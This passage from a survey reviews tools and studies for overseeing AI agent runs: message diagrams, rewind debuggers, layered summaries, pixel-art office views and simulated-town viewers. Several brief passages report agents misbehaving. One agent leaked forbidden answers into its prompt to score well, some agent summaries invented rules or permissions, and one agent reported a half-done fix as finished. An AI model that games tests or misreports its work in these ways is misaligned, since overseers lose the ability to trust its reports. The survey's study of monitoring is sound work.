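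In an experiment, Beschastnikh and colleagues gave 39 people, nearly all of them students, an hour to answer 15 questions about recorded runs. At random, 24 received ShiViz and a ten-minute introduction to it, while 15 worked from the raw logs. These are some of the results:

| Question | Correct with raw logs | Correct with ShiViz |
|---|---|---|
| Which two machines exchange requests and responses? | 33% | 96% |
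| How many such exchanges are there? | 20% | 75% |
| How many messages does one machine send to another? | 47% | 79% |
| Which thread behaves most like a given thread? (average of two questions) | 7% | 61% |
| Which machine starts the broadcast? | 100% | 96% |
| Which machines log a particular event? | 87% | 63% |
| Why do two runs look different? | 7% | 12.5% |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant for six of the 15 questions, and the ShiViz group did better on all six. The diagram helped most when the answer depended on the exchanges between machines. A text search of the log worked at least as well for finding a particular event, and hardly anyone in either group could explain why two runs had diverged. People overseeing agents would probably see some of the same benefit, but the programs in this experiment sent short messages under fixed protocols, whereas an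 arrow between two agents may stand for several paragraphs that the reader still has to open.

Merging local events would let an overseer of the shop skip much of the reading between lines 33 and 88. But if the software counts only messages as communication, it will treat A's rewrite as a local event and merge it into a circle with routine events.

Size also limits message diagrams. ShiViz couldn't display one researcher's log of about 70 million events, so she worked with about 4,000 of them. Agent runs usually have far fewer events, but a diagram with dozens of agents would be too wide for most screens.

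Bollig and colleagues use charts to specify how agents should coordinate, and one of their examples suggests what an overseer could gain from a chart of a recorded run. A planner sends its plan to a human reviewer and then immediately to an agent that executes it. The reviewer's comments go to an orchestrator, which waits for them before finalising the result. The chart shows no arrow from the reviewer to the executor, so the executor may finish before the reviewer has opened the plan. Someone who read "plan reviewed" and "plan executed" in a log could easily mistake the review for a safeguard.

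### Rewinding a run with AGDebugger

A diagram can show that a message came before a mistake, but not whether a different message would have prevented it. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, which lets a developer test this by trying a different message.

In interviews, five Microsoft developers who had built multi-agent systems said a single task could produce more than 100 messages, which they saved as one long text file and read afterwards. They wanted to pause a run, step through it, and return to the last point where the agents were making progress. But they had to restart from the beginning after every change and wait for the problem to recur, which it sometimes didn't.

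In the framework that AGDebugger uses, all messages between agents pass through a central queue. The developer can let the queue run, release one message at a time, or pause to send a new message to one or all agents. Before an agent processes a message, AGDebugger saves every agent's state. When the developer edits an old message or resets to it, the tool restores the saved states and continues from there in a new branch, keeping the original.

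The restored state is only approximate. For the agent that browses the web, AGDebugger saves the page's address and scroll position, but not everything running on the page. It also can't undo actions with outside effects, such as sending an email.

An overview makes long histories easier to follow by showing each message as a rectangle in a column, with each reset adding another column beside it. The reader can colour the rectangles by message type, sender or recipient, but only by one at a time, so seeing who wrote to whom requires switching between the sender and recipient colours.

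In the shop, a developer could return to 10:05:09, send B a message that prices are now in cents, and see whether B still multiplies by 100. This might or might not restore the earlier contents of prices.json, depending on which parts of the agents' state their developer had chosen to save.

Epperson and colleagues tested the tool on two failed runs of Magentic-One, Microsoft's team of five agents. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. One question asked how many at-bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The agents exchanged 71 messages and answered it incorrectly.

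In the first part of the study, six people looked for the errors in both runs, with 15 minutes for each. They used AGDebugger for one run and a reduced version, without resets or the overview, for the other. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred the full one. The logs were 6,368 and 7,230 words long and would take about 27 and 30 minutes to read at 238 words a minute, so most participants probably didn't read either log in full. On average, they read for about ten of the 15 minutes before trying an edit.

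In the second part, eight other people received a list of these errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. Only two succeeded, both by editing a message near the start. Of the group's 24 edits, 14 added more specific instructions. For example, one participant changed a request to find the player with the most walks into an instruction to sort the table by walks and use the first row. Participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 and the overview 4.1.

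They were often unsure whether an edit had worked, because a language model can respond differently to the same message. One successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that the edited message caused the failure. A developer would need to repeat the run several times both with and without the edit.

### Layers of summary in DiLLS

Sheng and colleagues built DiLLS to shorten the record itself. It organises a run into levels taken from activity theory, a framework for describing human behaviour. In their everyday example, organising a volunteer event is an activity, coordinating the volunteers is an action, and sending an email is an operation. For agents, the levels are:

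- **Activity:** the whole attempt to answer the user's request, including each plan, why it failed, and the status of its actions.
- **Action:** the steps the agents took towards one part of a plan, with a short result for each.
- **Operation:** the log of a single step.

An ordinary log lacks much of the information needed for the top level, so DiLLS uses structured prompts to make the agent system report its plan, judge whether it is making progress and explain why it is revising the plan. After the run, it uses further prompts to get summaries of what each operation was for. Sheng and colleagues adapted the prompts from Magentic-One, which already prompts its orchestrator for some of this information.

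The activity level is a table that lists each plan's actions, the agents involved, and whether each action was completed, failed or never started. DiLLS groups consecutive steps by whether they made progress and gives each group a short summary. A warning icon between two plans opens the system's own explanation of what went wrong. The user then decides which failure matters, a judgement that automatic fault-finding tools try to make. AgentLens, a tool for simulated societies, also groups small events into larger behaviours.

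DiLLS covers only centralised systems, where an orchestrator makes the plan and can report on it. In a decentralised team or a shared message pool, agents often mix planning with acting, and there may be no overall plan to ask about. Sheng and colleagues suggest that a separate observer agent could infer the higher levels from the log, but they haven't built one.

The DiLLS study had 12 participants, all of whom had developed multi-agent systems. Each had 20 minutes per run to diagnose two failed Magentic-One runs on GAIA questions, using DiLLS for one and a baseline interface for the other. The baseline was a reduced version of DiLLS that showed the logs in chronological order instead of the layered views.

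| Measure | Logs only | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures found by all three people who examined the run | 20% | 58% |
| Share of failures found by only one of the three | 50% | 17% |

The differences in failures found and in confidence were statistically significant. Participants also reported a lower workload with DiLLS on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, effort and similar strains. DiLLS helped most with spotting impractical plans and skipped actions, which are hard to notice without an overview of the run.

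These results are less conclusive than they look, because the study had no list of the failures that actually occurred. Participants had to cite evidence for each failure they reported, but some reports could still have been wrong. The higher agreement is also ambiguous, because if DiLLS marks an action as failed, three people who see the mark will probably all report it, whether or not the mark is correct. Participants also had a tutorial and 15 minutes of practice with DiLLS, and the study did not compare it with a full commercial trace viewer.

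AGDebugger's overview helped people navigate the record but did not condense the messages' content, and it did not improve their descriptions of errors. DiLLS condensed the content, and people found more failures. Both studies used Magentic-One, so condensing may explain the difference, but evidence from six people and two different measures is not enough to establish that.

Both tools also focus on one run at a time. *InconLens* (2026) identifies this as a gap because developers need to know why agents behave differently when they repeat the same task.

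### Two linked graphs in AgentSeer

*AgentSeer* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits a run into two graphs. The action graph shows the language models' actions in chronological order, with arrows for the flow of information. An action might be writing a response, calling a tool or contacting another agent. The component graph shows how the system's agents, tools, long-term memory and each agent's short-term memory connect. Selecting an action highlights the components it involved.

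Their demonstration has six agents that analyse an online shop's sales: a manager, four specialist analysts and an agent that prepares the final report. An overseer could follow the analysis in the action graph, then check in the component graph whether two analysts had used the same memory, which a message diagram would not show. Files are not a component type, though, so prices.json would appear only in the inputs and outputs of the actions that used it.

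A program with fixed rules builds both graphs from the recorded spans without relying on a language model's interpretation, so the same record always produces the same graphs. But the graphs can show why a plan failed only if an agent recorded the reason. Wicaksono and colleagues demonstrated the graphs but didn't test whether they help people understand a run better.

### What a summary can lose

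Software can also summarize a run by counting its events. HoneyHive, another monitoring company, offers a view with a divider between a user's message and the agent's reply, showing how many model calls, tool calls, handoffs and errors occurred in between. A count can't contain an invented explanation, but it doesn't show which of 40 tool calls mattered. A sentence written by a model can identify those calls, if it is correct.

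*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) offers some evidence of how often such sentences are wrong. It examined the summaries that agents write for themselves so they can continue a long task. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of them contained a restriction with no basis in the record, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained a permission with no basis. In one example, an agent's summary turned a rejection in the record into a rule that the action needed approval. The true rates could be higher, because the AI models that confirmed the errors checked only summaries that a set of rules had flagged.

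These figures concern permissions, and summaries written for an overseer may have different error rates. But even a low rate matters when a tool displays many summaries. If each summary had an independent 1 in 50 chance of being wrong, there would be a 64% chance of at least one error in a run condensed into 50 summaries.

Omissions are harder to measure than invented content. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts checked graphs drawn from the runs of scientific agents and judged 98% of the nodes and 96% of the links correct. These percentages cover only what was in the graphs, so a graph that left out half of the real links could still score 100%.

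A summary could hide the problem with the mug even if every statement in it were true. Suppose it included "A reformatted the price file to avoid rounding errors" and "B completed the checkout, and the tests passed." A reader could conclude that all is well, because the summary omits the change from euros to cents and the fact that B never reopened the file.

Most of these tools let the reader go from the shorter version back to the record:

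| Tool | How it shortens the run | How the reader gets back to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb's Agent Timeline | Draws a lane for each agent | Clicking a model call opens its prompt and response, and the full trace is available from there |
| Agent ATO | Tags steps by rule | Clicking a step opens its tool results and command output |
| ShiViz | Merges local events | The log stays beside the diagram, and clicking an event highlights its line |
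| AGDebugger | Draws a rectangle for each message | Clicking a rectangle scrolls to the full message |
| DiLLS | Uses a language model to summarise | Clicking a progress group opens its operations, and clicking an operation opens its log |
| AgentSeer | Builds graphs by rule | Each action contains its complete input and output |

One participant in the DiLLS study used this route to catch a questionable judgement. After revising their plan, the agents found an article's address again but still couldn't extract the information they needed. DiLLS showed that the system had judged this to be progress. She opened the details and concluded that the agents had not taken into account everything they had learned under the earlier plan.

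She looked because the summary contradicted what she could see. The summary of the shop contains no such contradiction, so an overseer would have little reason to open the log. A link back to the record helps a reader check a doubtful statement, but there is no link for something the summary omits.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who regularly work with coding agents. The participants questioned summaries written by the agents, which often described actions without evidence that could be checked. They preferred views based on observable actions, but the interviews don't show whether such views help them find more faults.

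A safer design would link every sentence of a summary to the relevant log lines and run fixed checks on the full record. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that current systems often record sources and tool calls but offer limited support for tying individual claims to evidence or tracing information from one agent to another. In the shop, a link from the sentence about the price file would take the overseer to line 33, but the overseer would need a fixed check, such as the earlier rule about rereading changed files, to learn that B was still using the old prices.

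## Does showing working agents in an office or game world help people follow them?

Some monitoring tools draw each agent as a character in an office, a fantasy kingdom or a map of the project's files. Such displays, called spatial views, place agents or their work in a room, map or game world. An overseer can take in a spatial view at a glance but has to read the diagrams and summaries described in the previous section. It is still unclear whether spatial views help people follow agents. In the main study so far, eight people answered questions about a run faster with a tool that includes an office view, but the answers were in the tool's detailed tabs, not in the office itself.

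### From log entry to animated character

Pixel Agents, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, is a simple example. According to Fast Company's *This charming pixel art game solves one of AI coding's most annoying UX problems*, Pablo De Lucca developed it so that people could see at a glance what their agents are doing, without searching through terminal tabs. He also finds characters in a space more engaging to watch than lines of text.

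The project's documentation, *Pixel Agents*, explains how the extension turns a log into an office:

1. Claude Code writes each session's events to a transcript file as it works. Pixel Agents watches the file and doesn't change Claude Code in any way.
2. When a tool call appears in the file, the extension matches it to an activity. Writing code becomes typing, and searching files becomes reading.
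3. A state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them, takes the character from idle to walking and then to typing or reading. A path-finding routine works out its route across the room.
4. The extension keeps redrawing the office, as a video game does.

A speech bubble appears when an agent is waiting for an answer or permission, and an optional chime sounds when the agent finishes its turn. Subagents appear as extra characters linked to their parent. The user arranges the walls and furniture, and can move a character by clicking it and then another seat.

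### What the animation leaves out

Three events from the online shop show how much disappears between the transcript and the screen:

| Event | Animation | What the overseer can't see |
|---|---|---|
| B reads prices.json | Reading | The mug costs 19.90, so B assumes euros |
| A rewrites prices.json | Typing | The prices are now in cents |
| B writes checkout.py | Typing | The code multiplies every price by 100 |

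The animation depends on the kind of tool, not on what the agent did with it, so A's change of unit and B's mistake look the same. An agent that keeps repeating a failed edit would also look busy, and someone watching the office could easily mistake the typing for progress.

*Pixel Agents* also leaves out most of the exchange between agents. It draws only the relationship between a parent and its subagents, and lists communication within agent teams as a future feature. The office is therefore a status view, even though it looks like a place where colleagues work together. Two agents sitting side by side may never have exchanged a message, because their positions depend only on the seating.

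Even the status can be wrong, because Claude Code's transcripts contain no clear signal that an agent has finished its turn or is waiting for the user. The extension guesses from idle timers and the recorded length of turns, a method that "often misfires", according to the documentation. A timer can't easily distinguish an agent waiting for permission from one running a ten-minute test, because either may leave the transcript unchanged for a while. A short timer therefore causes false alarms, while a long one delays the overseer's response to real questions. The extension can also lose track of which character belongs to which terminal when the user opens and closes terminals quickly.

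A more reliable signal from the agent's own software would fix the timers, but the display would still lack the content of the work, because the extension discards it when it chooses an animation.

### Glanceable or decorative

The best argument for office and game views is that people already try to monitor agents at a glance. Ten of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed had arranged their screens so that they could see every session with one look. Those who put several windows side by side caught most changes of status but missed details because the windows were so small. A character with a speech bubble needs much less room than a terminal.

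In *Watching a game simulation to understand what my AI agents are up to*, Belshaw describes keeping a game-like view of coding agents on an old iPad connected to the main computer. The view shows each agent's status and when one needs attention, and Belshaw uses it to decide when to look more closely. Belshaw also finds it calmer than the agents' text, which scrolls past so quickly that it is off-putting. This is one person's account of a new tool, but the modest benefit it describes is plausible.

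Showing agents as characters may be mostly decorative. Microsoft's *Agent Terrarium* presents a desktop program in which agents wander through a landscape, wear hats and chase a ball. Its developer built it for fun, not efficiency, and doesn't use it every day, though it does accept files and tasks. The agents also exchange emoji greetings when they pass each other, which an overseer looking for signs of coordination could mistake for handoffs.

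Constant movement may also make it harder to see at a glance which agent needs help. ParallelPilot's cards blink only when an agent needs attention, but in an office where everyone is walking or typing, the character that needs help has to stand out from all that movement. None of these projects has measured how often or how quickly people notice it.

### What a position can mean

*Age of Agents*, a view in the style of a strategy game, uses a character's position to show what kind of work it is doing, whereas a character's seat in Pixel Agents is unrelated to its work. A server reads the transcripts of several coding tools and labels each session as thinking, working, resting or idle. Each session appears as a settler, who goes to a building that matches the tool in use: a forge for edits, a mage tower for web research and a mine for terminal commands. Tokens pile up in a storehouse, and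 each project is a separate city.

An overseer who has learned what each building represents can see what kind of work each agent is doing. But the distance between agents doesn't show how closely their work is related. Two agents at the forge are both editing, but their files may be unrelated, and an agent in the mine may be working on the same program as one of them.

*AgentCraft* (Salomon, 2026) describes a map more closely tied to the work. It shows the computer's file system, with directories as areas and files as rooms. An agent's position shows which file it is working on, so two agents in the same room may be about to interfere with each other. A separate list records which agent changed each file and when. Salomon also proposes a heat map of where agents' work overlaps, to expose collisions and perhaps prevent them.

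This would help only partly in the shop, because the overseer would still need to see reads and writes in time order to find the fault. B reads prices.json at 10:02:19 and has moved on to the payment manual by 10:05:04. A rewrites the prices five seconds later, so a live map would probably never show the two in the room together. A heat map that added up visits would give a useful hint by marking the file as shared, but it would count D's harmless visit at 10:06:30 as much as B's. The list of changes would show A's rewrite but not B's earlier read.

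AgentCraft also borrows a habit from strategy game players, who jump quickly from one unit that needs orders to the next. Salomon could use more agents at once this way, but only for a short time, because keeping so many ideas in mind was tiring. The interface made it faster to reach an agent that needed help, but dealing with each agent still took thought.

In simulated towns, a character's location affects whom it meets and what it can perceive, so a map shows part of what happens in the run. A coding agent has no location except the files and machines it uses, so the designer of an office display has to make one up.

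### An office with detailed tabs

A spatial view could keep its simple pictures and put the missing detail one click away. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of this kind, with a pixel-art office as its dashboard and a desk for each agent. The user starts a task by choosing an empty desk and typing a prompt, and can group agents into teams that share files. Subagents appear as small figures beside the desk of the agent that started them.

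Each desk has tabs for the agent's activity, task, files and debugging messages. The activity feed separates the agent's reasoning and text from its tool calls and their results. Other tabs show how long each part of the work took and what happened in the terminal. AgentGUI works mainly with Hermes, an open-source agent, and has experimental support for agents built on the software behind Claude Code.

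Zhao and colleagues compared AgentGUI with the Hermes Dashboard, the agent's own trace viewer. They recorded four runs, two in which an agent trained a program to classify medical images and two in which it improved a prompt for answering medical exam questions. The runs lasted between 19 and 40 minutes, and the researchers wrote 14 or 15 questions about each. The questions covered the agent's overall activity, the time it spent on each part, the files it produced, its terminal commands and the problems it ran into.

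Eight people each examined two runs, one from each task, using a different interface for each. Four started with AgentGUI and four with the dashboard. Two people examined each run in each interface, so no single run could give one interface an advantage. Participants had five minutes to explore each interface, and the quiz included directions to the relevant information.

| Measure | Result | p-value |
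|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 seconds with the dashboard, 90 with AgentGUI | 0.023 |
| Correct answers | 80% with the dashboard, 93% with AgentGUI | 0.031 |
| Questions about how the agent spent its time | 59 seconds faster with AgentGUI | 0.008 |
| Questions about the files it produced | 74 seconds faster with AgentGUI | 0.023 |

Participants answered all five types of question faster on average with AgentGUI, though only the two differences in the table were statistically significant. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration on questions adapted from the NASA Task Load Index, and these differences were statistically significant.

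Saving 55 seconds per question shortens each run's quiz by about 13 minutes. That is a large practical difference, but the quiz still took about 22 minutes with AgentGUI, roughly as long as the agent had needed for each of the three shorter runs. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because a single score of 50% pulled down the dashboard's average. The other seven dashboard scores average about 84%.

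### What eight people can establish

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the interface made no difference. Zhao and colleagues calculated theirs with a sign-flip test, which is simple enough to do by hand.

The test subtracts each person's result with the dashboard from their result with AgentGUI. If the interface had no effect, each difference was equally likely to be positive or negative. With eight people, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of signs. The test calculates the average difference for each combination, and the p-value is the fraction of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

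The smallest possible count is two. The real combination always counts, and so does its mirror image, with every sign reversed, because the test is two-sided and treats a large advantage for either interface alike. The smallest p-value with eight people is therefore

2/256 ≈ 0.0078

and it occurs only when all eight differences point the same way. The 0.008 for questions about time is this minimum, so every participant was faster with AgentGUI on those questions.

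The overall p-value for speed, 0.023, is 6/256, so exactly one of the eight people was slower with AgentGUI. If nobody had been slower, it would have been 2/256. If two people had been slower, it would have been at least 8/256, because reversing the sign for either or both of them gives three combinations more extreme than the real one.

The direction of the effect was thus very consistent within this group, but eight people are too few to support firm claims about each type of question. When researchers run several tests, one may look significant by chance, so they commonly divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For speed on five types of question, the threshold becomes 0.01, and only the result for questions about time meets it. If the five matching tests of accuracy count as well, the threshold falls to 0.005, which no result from eight people could reach. With nine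 people, the lowest possible p-value would be 2/512, or about 0.004.

Zhao and colleagues also describe their participants as rather homogeneous, so the results may not carry over to other users.

### Which part of AgentGUI helped?

Both interfaces contained the same kinds of information but arranged them differently:

| Information | AgentGUI | Hermes Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Activity feed | Sessions tab |
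| Tool calls and results | A separate card for each type | Blocks within the text |
| Time spent on each part | Chart | Timestamps on messages |
| Files written | Files tab | File directory |
| Terminal output | Console tab | Blocks within the text |

None of the results in this table depend on the office. A person can work out how long an agent spent training a model faster from a chart than by subtracting timestamps. The results support well-organised tabs, much as the study of DiLLS supported layered summaries. To measure the effect of the office itself, researchers would need to compare AgentGUI with a version that opened the same tabs from a plain list of agents.

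The participants also read finished runs one at a time. They didn't have to watch several agents at once, notice which one needed help or trace information from one agent to another. Those are the tasks where an office full of characters might matter.

Two of the recorded runs show why an overseer has to open an agent's desk and read its activity feed. Both agents were supposed to write a prompt that would help a model answer medical questions in general. One put the answers to the practice questions into its final prompt, which its instructions forbade. That prompt scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the test questions. The other agent started to do the same, noticed, and rewrote its prompt. Their characters would look alike at their desks, but an overseer could see what each agent had done by reading the feeds.

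AgentGUI has an automated manager that does some of this reading. It splits the task into checkable criteria, looks for evidence in the transcript and files, then either marks the desk as solved or sends the agent back with comments. In principle, that mark is more reliable than a "finished" label because it follows a separate check.

Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on a task that required an agent to create 15 files from an invented patient's records, with 50 runs for each of four small models. One audit raised the share of completed tasks from 10% to 26% for the smallest model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The biggest gain, from 44% to 78%, came with a model that had often tried to save its files in places the system didn't allow. But a task counted as complete if the files were present, even if their contents were wrong. The experiment also didn't test giving the agent a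 second attempt without comments, so the manager may account for only part of the gains.

### A desk to come back to

Another argument for spatial views concerns people who leave their agents working and return later. Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026), in *Omo*, give the example of someone who asks an agent to keep the line breaks in a worksheet, both in the preview and in the exported PDF, and then goes to a meeting. An hour later the agent reports that it is done, although it has fixed only the preview. Hapuarachchi and Edwards separate three things that a tool might do for this person:

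- **Execution continuity** keeps the agent's process running after the person closes the window.
- **Workspace recognition** helps the person find the right piece of work again.
- **Context recovery** helps the person reconstruct the goal, what has changed and a sensible next instruction.

Existing software such as tmux can already keep terminal sessions alive in the background. Omo uses tmux and gives each piece of work a fixed place to make it easier to find. Hapuarachchi and Edwards hypothesize that returning to that place will also remind people what they meant to do there.

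They built two versions of the idea. Omo Space is an addition to Minecraft in which people build rooms whose computers and screens are live terminals on their own machine. Omo Theia, released in November 2026, puts similar rooms and desks into a programming environment, where users can go from a desk to a list of the agent's code changes in one step. Another Minecraft workspace, also called AgentCraft but separate from Salomon's, shows worker agents walking to their desks. Omo instead places the user's own terminal sessions in its rooms, whichever agent is running in them.

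In one of Hapuarachchi and Edwards's own screenshots, the status label on a desk reads "working" while the terminal behind it shows that the agent is done. They concluded that people can use a label to decide where to look, but need the output to find out what happened. Even a correct label would not have helped with the worksheet, because the agent really had stopped, and the missing repair to the PDF shows up only in the changes to the code.

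The same caution applies to Omo's own actions. When Omo drafts an instruction for an agent, it pastes the text into the terminal but leaves the user to submit it, because the terminal might be showing a login or an approval request instead of the agent. If Omo submitted the text based on a wrong guess about the agent's state, it could approve something by accident.

Hapuarachchi and Edwards have used Omo Space for their own work since October 2026, with a room for each stage of the work, and about 30 members of their community report building their own worlds. They say none of this is evidence that such places help anyone else. They also point out that a familiar desk may make people feel they understand work they haven't checked.

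### What older experiments found about places

Research on memory for locations gives some support to the hope behind Omo. Robertson, Czerwinski and colleagues (1998) tested Data Mountain, a display on which people arranged small pictures of web pages on a surface drawn in three dimensions. People found pages reliably faster with it than with a browser's bookmarks, and in later work they could still find them quickly after several months. But bookmarks lacked the pictures, the stable places that people chose themselves, and the impression of depth, and any of these could have helped.

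Depth was probably not the reason. Researchers later built flat and three-dimensional versions of a similar system that were otherwise identical. People stored and found pages slightly faster with the flat version, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they clearly preferred the three-dimensional one. In another experiment, which used both physical and on-screen arrangements, people performed worse the more freely they could place things in depth, and they found the displays with more depth more cluttered. So people liking an office or game world is weak evidence that it helps them.

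One experiment, by Tavanti and Lind, did find that participants remembered the locations of letters of the alphabet better with a three-dimensional display. Cockburn, in *Revisiting 2D vs 3D Implications on Spatial Memory*, considered it the most compelling in favour of three dimensions, but it had left some other factors uncontrolled.

The evidence for stable positions is stronger. In an experiment with 700 items, people returned to an item faster when every item stayed in place than when the display split the items into pages and rearranged them after every search. Overall times were similar, so the advantage was only in finding an item again. An overseer with hundreds of past sessions might benefit too, but most of the developers in the ParallelPilot interviews ran about three at once, and three sessions are easy to find in any list.

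All these experiments tested workspace recognition, because people had to find an item that had stayed the same. An agent's work changes while its overseer is away, and an overseer who remembers where the agent's desk is still has to find out what changed. Context recovery would need a different kind of memory. Hapuarachchi and Edwards base their hypothesis on people's tendency to recall material better in the place where they learned it. But they also cite experiments by Radvansky, Krawietz and Tamplin (2011) in which walking through a doorway into a new room caused forgetting. In one of them, going back to the original room did not restore the memory. If the same happens on a screen, giving each project its own room could make people forget a little each time they switch.

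Hapuarachchi and Edwards plan to test this directly but have not yet run the study. Each participant will use three interfaces that give access to the same terminals, task descriptions and code changes: a list of well-named sessions, a flat layout with fixed positions, and an Omo room. Participants, including people who don't program for a living, will learn several small projects, then return after a short break and again the next day. By then an agent will have asked a question, made an incomplete repair or changed something unexpected.

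To pass, a participant will have to say what the work was for, describe what the agent did while they were away and choose a sensible next instruction. The researchers will record unsafe instructions separately, so a fast but wrong answer won't count as a success. If the room does better than the list but no better than the flat layout, the benefit comes from fixed positions and doesn't require a game world. If the list does as well as both, a good name is enough without either layout.

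## How are simulated societies of agents watched and questioned?

In a simulated society, agents play people, such as the residents of a town or the members of a rescue team. An agent's location matters because agents can usually talk only to others nearby, and they may not learn of something across town until another agent mentions it. A map of their movements therefore shows who could have told whom. An overseer can also ask an agent why it went to the park, but the answer may sound plausible and have little to do with the actual cause.

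### What a viewer of Smallville could learn

Many of these tools build on Smallville, the town of 25 agents in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). The town resembles a simple video game. At each step, a server sends every agent a list of the people and objects within a fixed visual range. The agent adds what it perceives to its memory stream, a timestamped list of observations in plain English.

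The whole memory stream is too long for a prompt, so the software ranks the memories. It scores each one for how recently the agent last used it, how important it is and how relevant it is to the current situation, then adds the three scores. Only the top-ranked memories go to the language model that decides what the agent does next, so a memory in the stream may play no part in the decision.

Viewers see small figures walking around the town, with emojis above their heads showing what they are doing. Clicking a figure opens a full sentence, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is checking her emails". Viewers can also replay the run. Some odd behavior is visible from the map alone, such as a few agents entering shops after closing time or walking into an occupied bathroom. The bathroom had room for only one person, but the agents assumed that several could use it because it was labeled "dorm bathroom".

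The map shows much less about how news travelled. Park and colleagues made one agent, Isabella, intend to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café, and another, Sam, intend to run for mayor. Five guests came to the party. Of the other 19 agents, seven had been invited and 12 had never heard of the party, but the map shows only that all 19 were elsewhere.

Park and colleagues interviewed all 25 agents after two simulated days. Thirteen knew about the party and eight knew who was running for mayor, up from one each at the start. For every agent that claimed to know, the researchers found the conversation in its memory stream where it had learned the news. They also asked the agents whether they knew one another. The share who did rose from 17% to 74% of the 300 possible pairs, and only six of the 453 answers to this question were invented.

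The researchers describe no such check on agents that denied knowing something. In a separate set of interviews, Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy but said he hadn't been following the election closely. Tom remembered planning to discuss the election at Isabella's party but wasn't sure there was a party. The counts of 13 and 8 may therefore be too low.

### How AgentLens traces behaviour

*AgentLens* asked eight people to explore a town of 25 agents with the usual replay (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024). They had to rewind and fast-forward the recording to work out which events had led to others. AgentLens keeps the replay's map and adds a chart with a coloured line for each agent. Time runs from left to right, and the height of a line shows the agent's location. When agents interact, their lines move closer together and the space between them is shaded. Clicking a point on a line moves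 the map to that agent and moment.

A single time point can contain hundreds of events for one agent, so AgentLens groups them into longer behaviours:

1. A language model writes a short description of what the agent was doing at each time point.
2. A second model turns each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Two neighbouring windows slide along the timeline. Where the descriptions in one differ sharply from those in the other, the software starts a new behaviour.

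The third step measures how varied a stretch of time is. For *n* time points with an average pairwise similarity of *s*, including each point's similarity to itself, the variety is *n*(1 − *s*). The score for a boundary is the variety of the two windows combined, minus the variety of each window alone.

Suppose an agent spends two time points writing and two eating lunch. Points with the same activity have a similarity of 1, and points with different activities have a similarity of 0.2. Half of the 16 comparisons give 1 and half give 0.2, so the average is 0.6 and the variety is 4 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.6. The writing window and the lunch window each have a variety of zero, so the boundary between them scores 1.6. If the agent had been writing throughout, the boundary would score zero.

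In one example, the method divided a writer's morning of 4,000 time points into five behaviours. It could divide one of these, "dedicated writing", into smaller behaviours such as gathering ideas and brainstorming. The overseer zooms in to see them.

The method deliberately ignores brief changes, but agents often learn things in a moment. In one of Lu and colleagues' cases, the summary showed that Sam was writing his novel. A search of all the agents' memories for "party" showed that he had also overheard Isabella and another agent discussing it, and the map confirmed that the three were in the same room. Nobody had addressed Sam, so a diagram of who messaged whom would also have missed what he overheard.

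To trace a cause, the overseer clicks one of an agent's operations, and AgentLens draws lines to earlier operations that may have led to it. If the agent software recorded which memories it retrieved for a decision, AgentLens uses those records to draw the lines. Otherwise, it looks for earlier operations with similar wording. One user traced why an agent called Ayesha had told John about the party. The lines led to an earlier conversation between Ayesha and Isabella, and the record showed that Isabella had invited Ayesha to help prepare.

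Similar wording is weak evidence of a cause. If Ayesha had heard about the party from three agents, AgentLens might link her decision to all three. It could also miss a cause that doesn't mention the party, such as an unfinished painting that keeps an agent at home.

The prompt behind a decision, which AgentLens displays, is better evidence because a memory that isn't in the prompt can't have affected the decision directly. But the prompt doesn't show which of its contents mattered. When Sam decided not to join the conversation he had overheard, his prompt included that he was Isabella's friend and that he didn't know the other agent well. The second fact is a natural explanation, but the record doesn't establish that it was the reason.

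Lu and colleagues tested AgentLens with 14 people, mostly students. The baseline interface had a replayable map and complete text logs. These are the average times for six short tasks:

| Task | Baseline, seconds | AgentLens, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, first task | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Single agent, second task | 88.8 | 44.5 |
| Interaction between agents, first task | 92.2 | 20.0 |
| Interaction between agents, second task | 81.6 | 38.2 |
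| Cause of a behaviour, first task | 29.4 | 17.8 |
| Cause of a behaviour, second task | 180.7 | 51.3 |

Participants were also more accurate with AgentLens, and both differences were statistically significant. With the baseline, six of the 14 failed the second task about causes. In longer tasks with AgentLens, nine people traced how a topic had spread and nine explained why a group of agents had gathered. Nearly all of them considered tracing the topic impossible with the baseline.

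The study shows that a replay with text logs is a poor tool for these questions. It gives less evidence about whether AgentLens finds the true causes. Participants rated the cause tracing 4.0 out of 5 for being credible and matching their expectations, but a wrong link that sounds sensible would also score well. They gave the whole tool 67.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, about average for that questionnaire.

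One participant noticed an agent observing another in the next room and pointed out that people can't see through walls. Anyone who assumed the walls on the map blocked agents' sight would have ruled out a way that information could actually pass between them. For viewers to work out who could have learned what, a map needs to show what each agent can perceive as well as where it is.

### Groups without a town

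Many simulated societies have no physical setting. *SocialFiVis* (Cao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates online communities whose members own and trade NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership of items such as artworks. Members influence one another through posts and trades, so SocialFiVis shows groups of members with similar habits and attitudes instead of a map.

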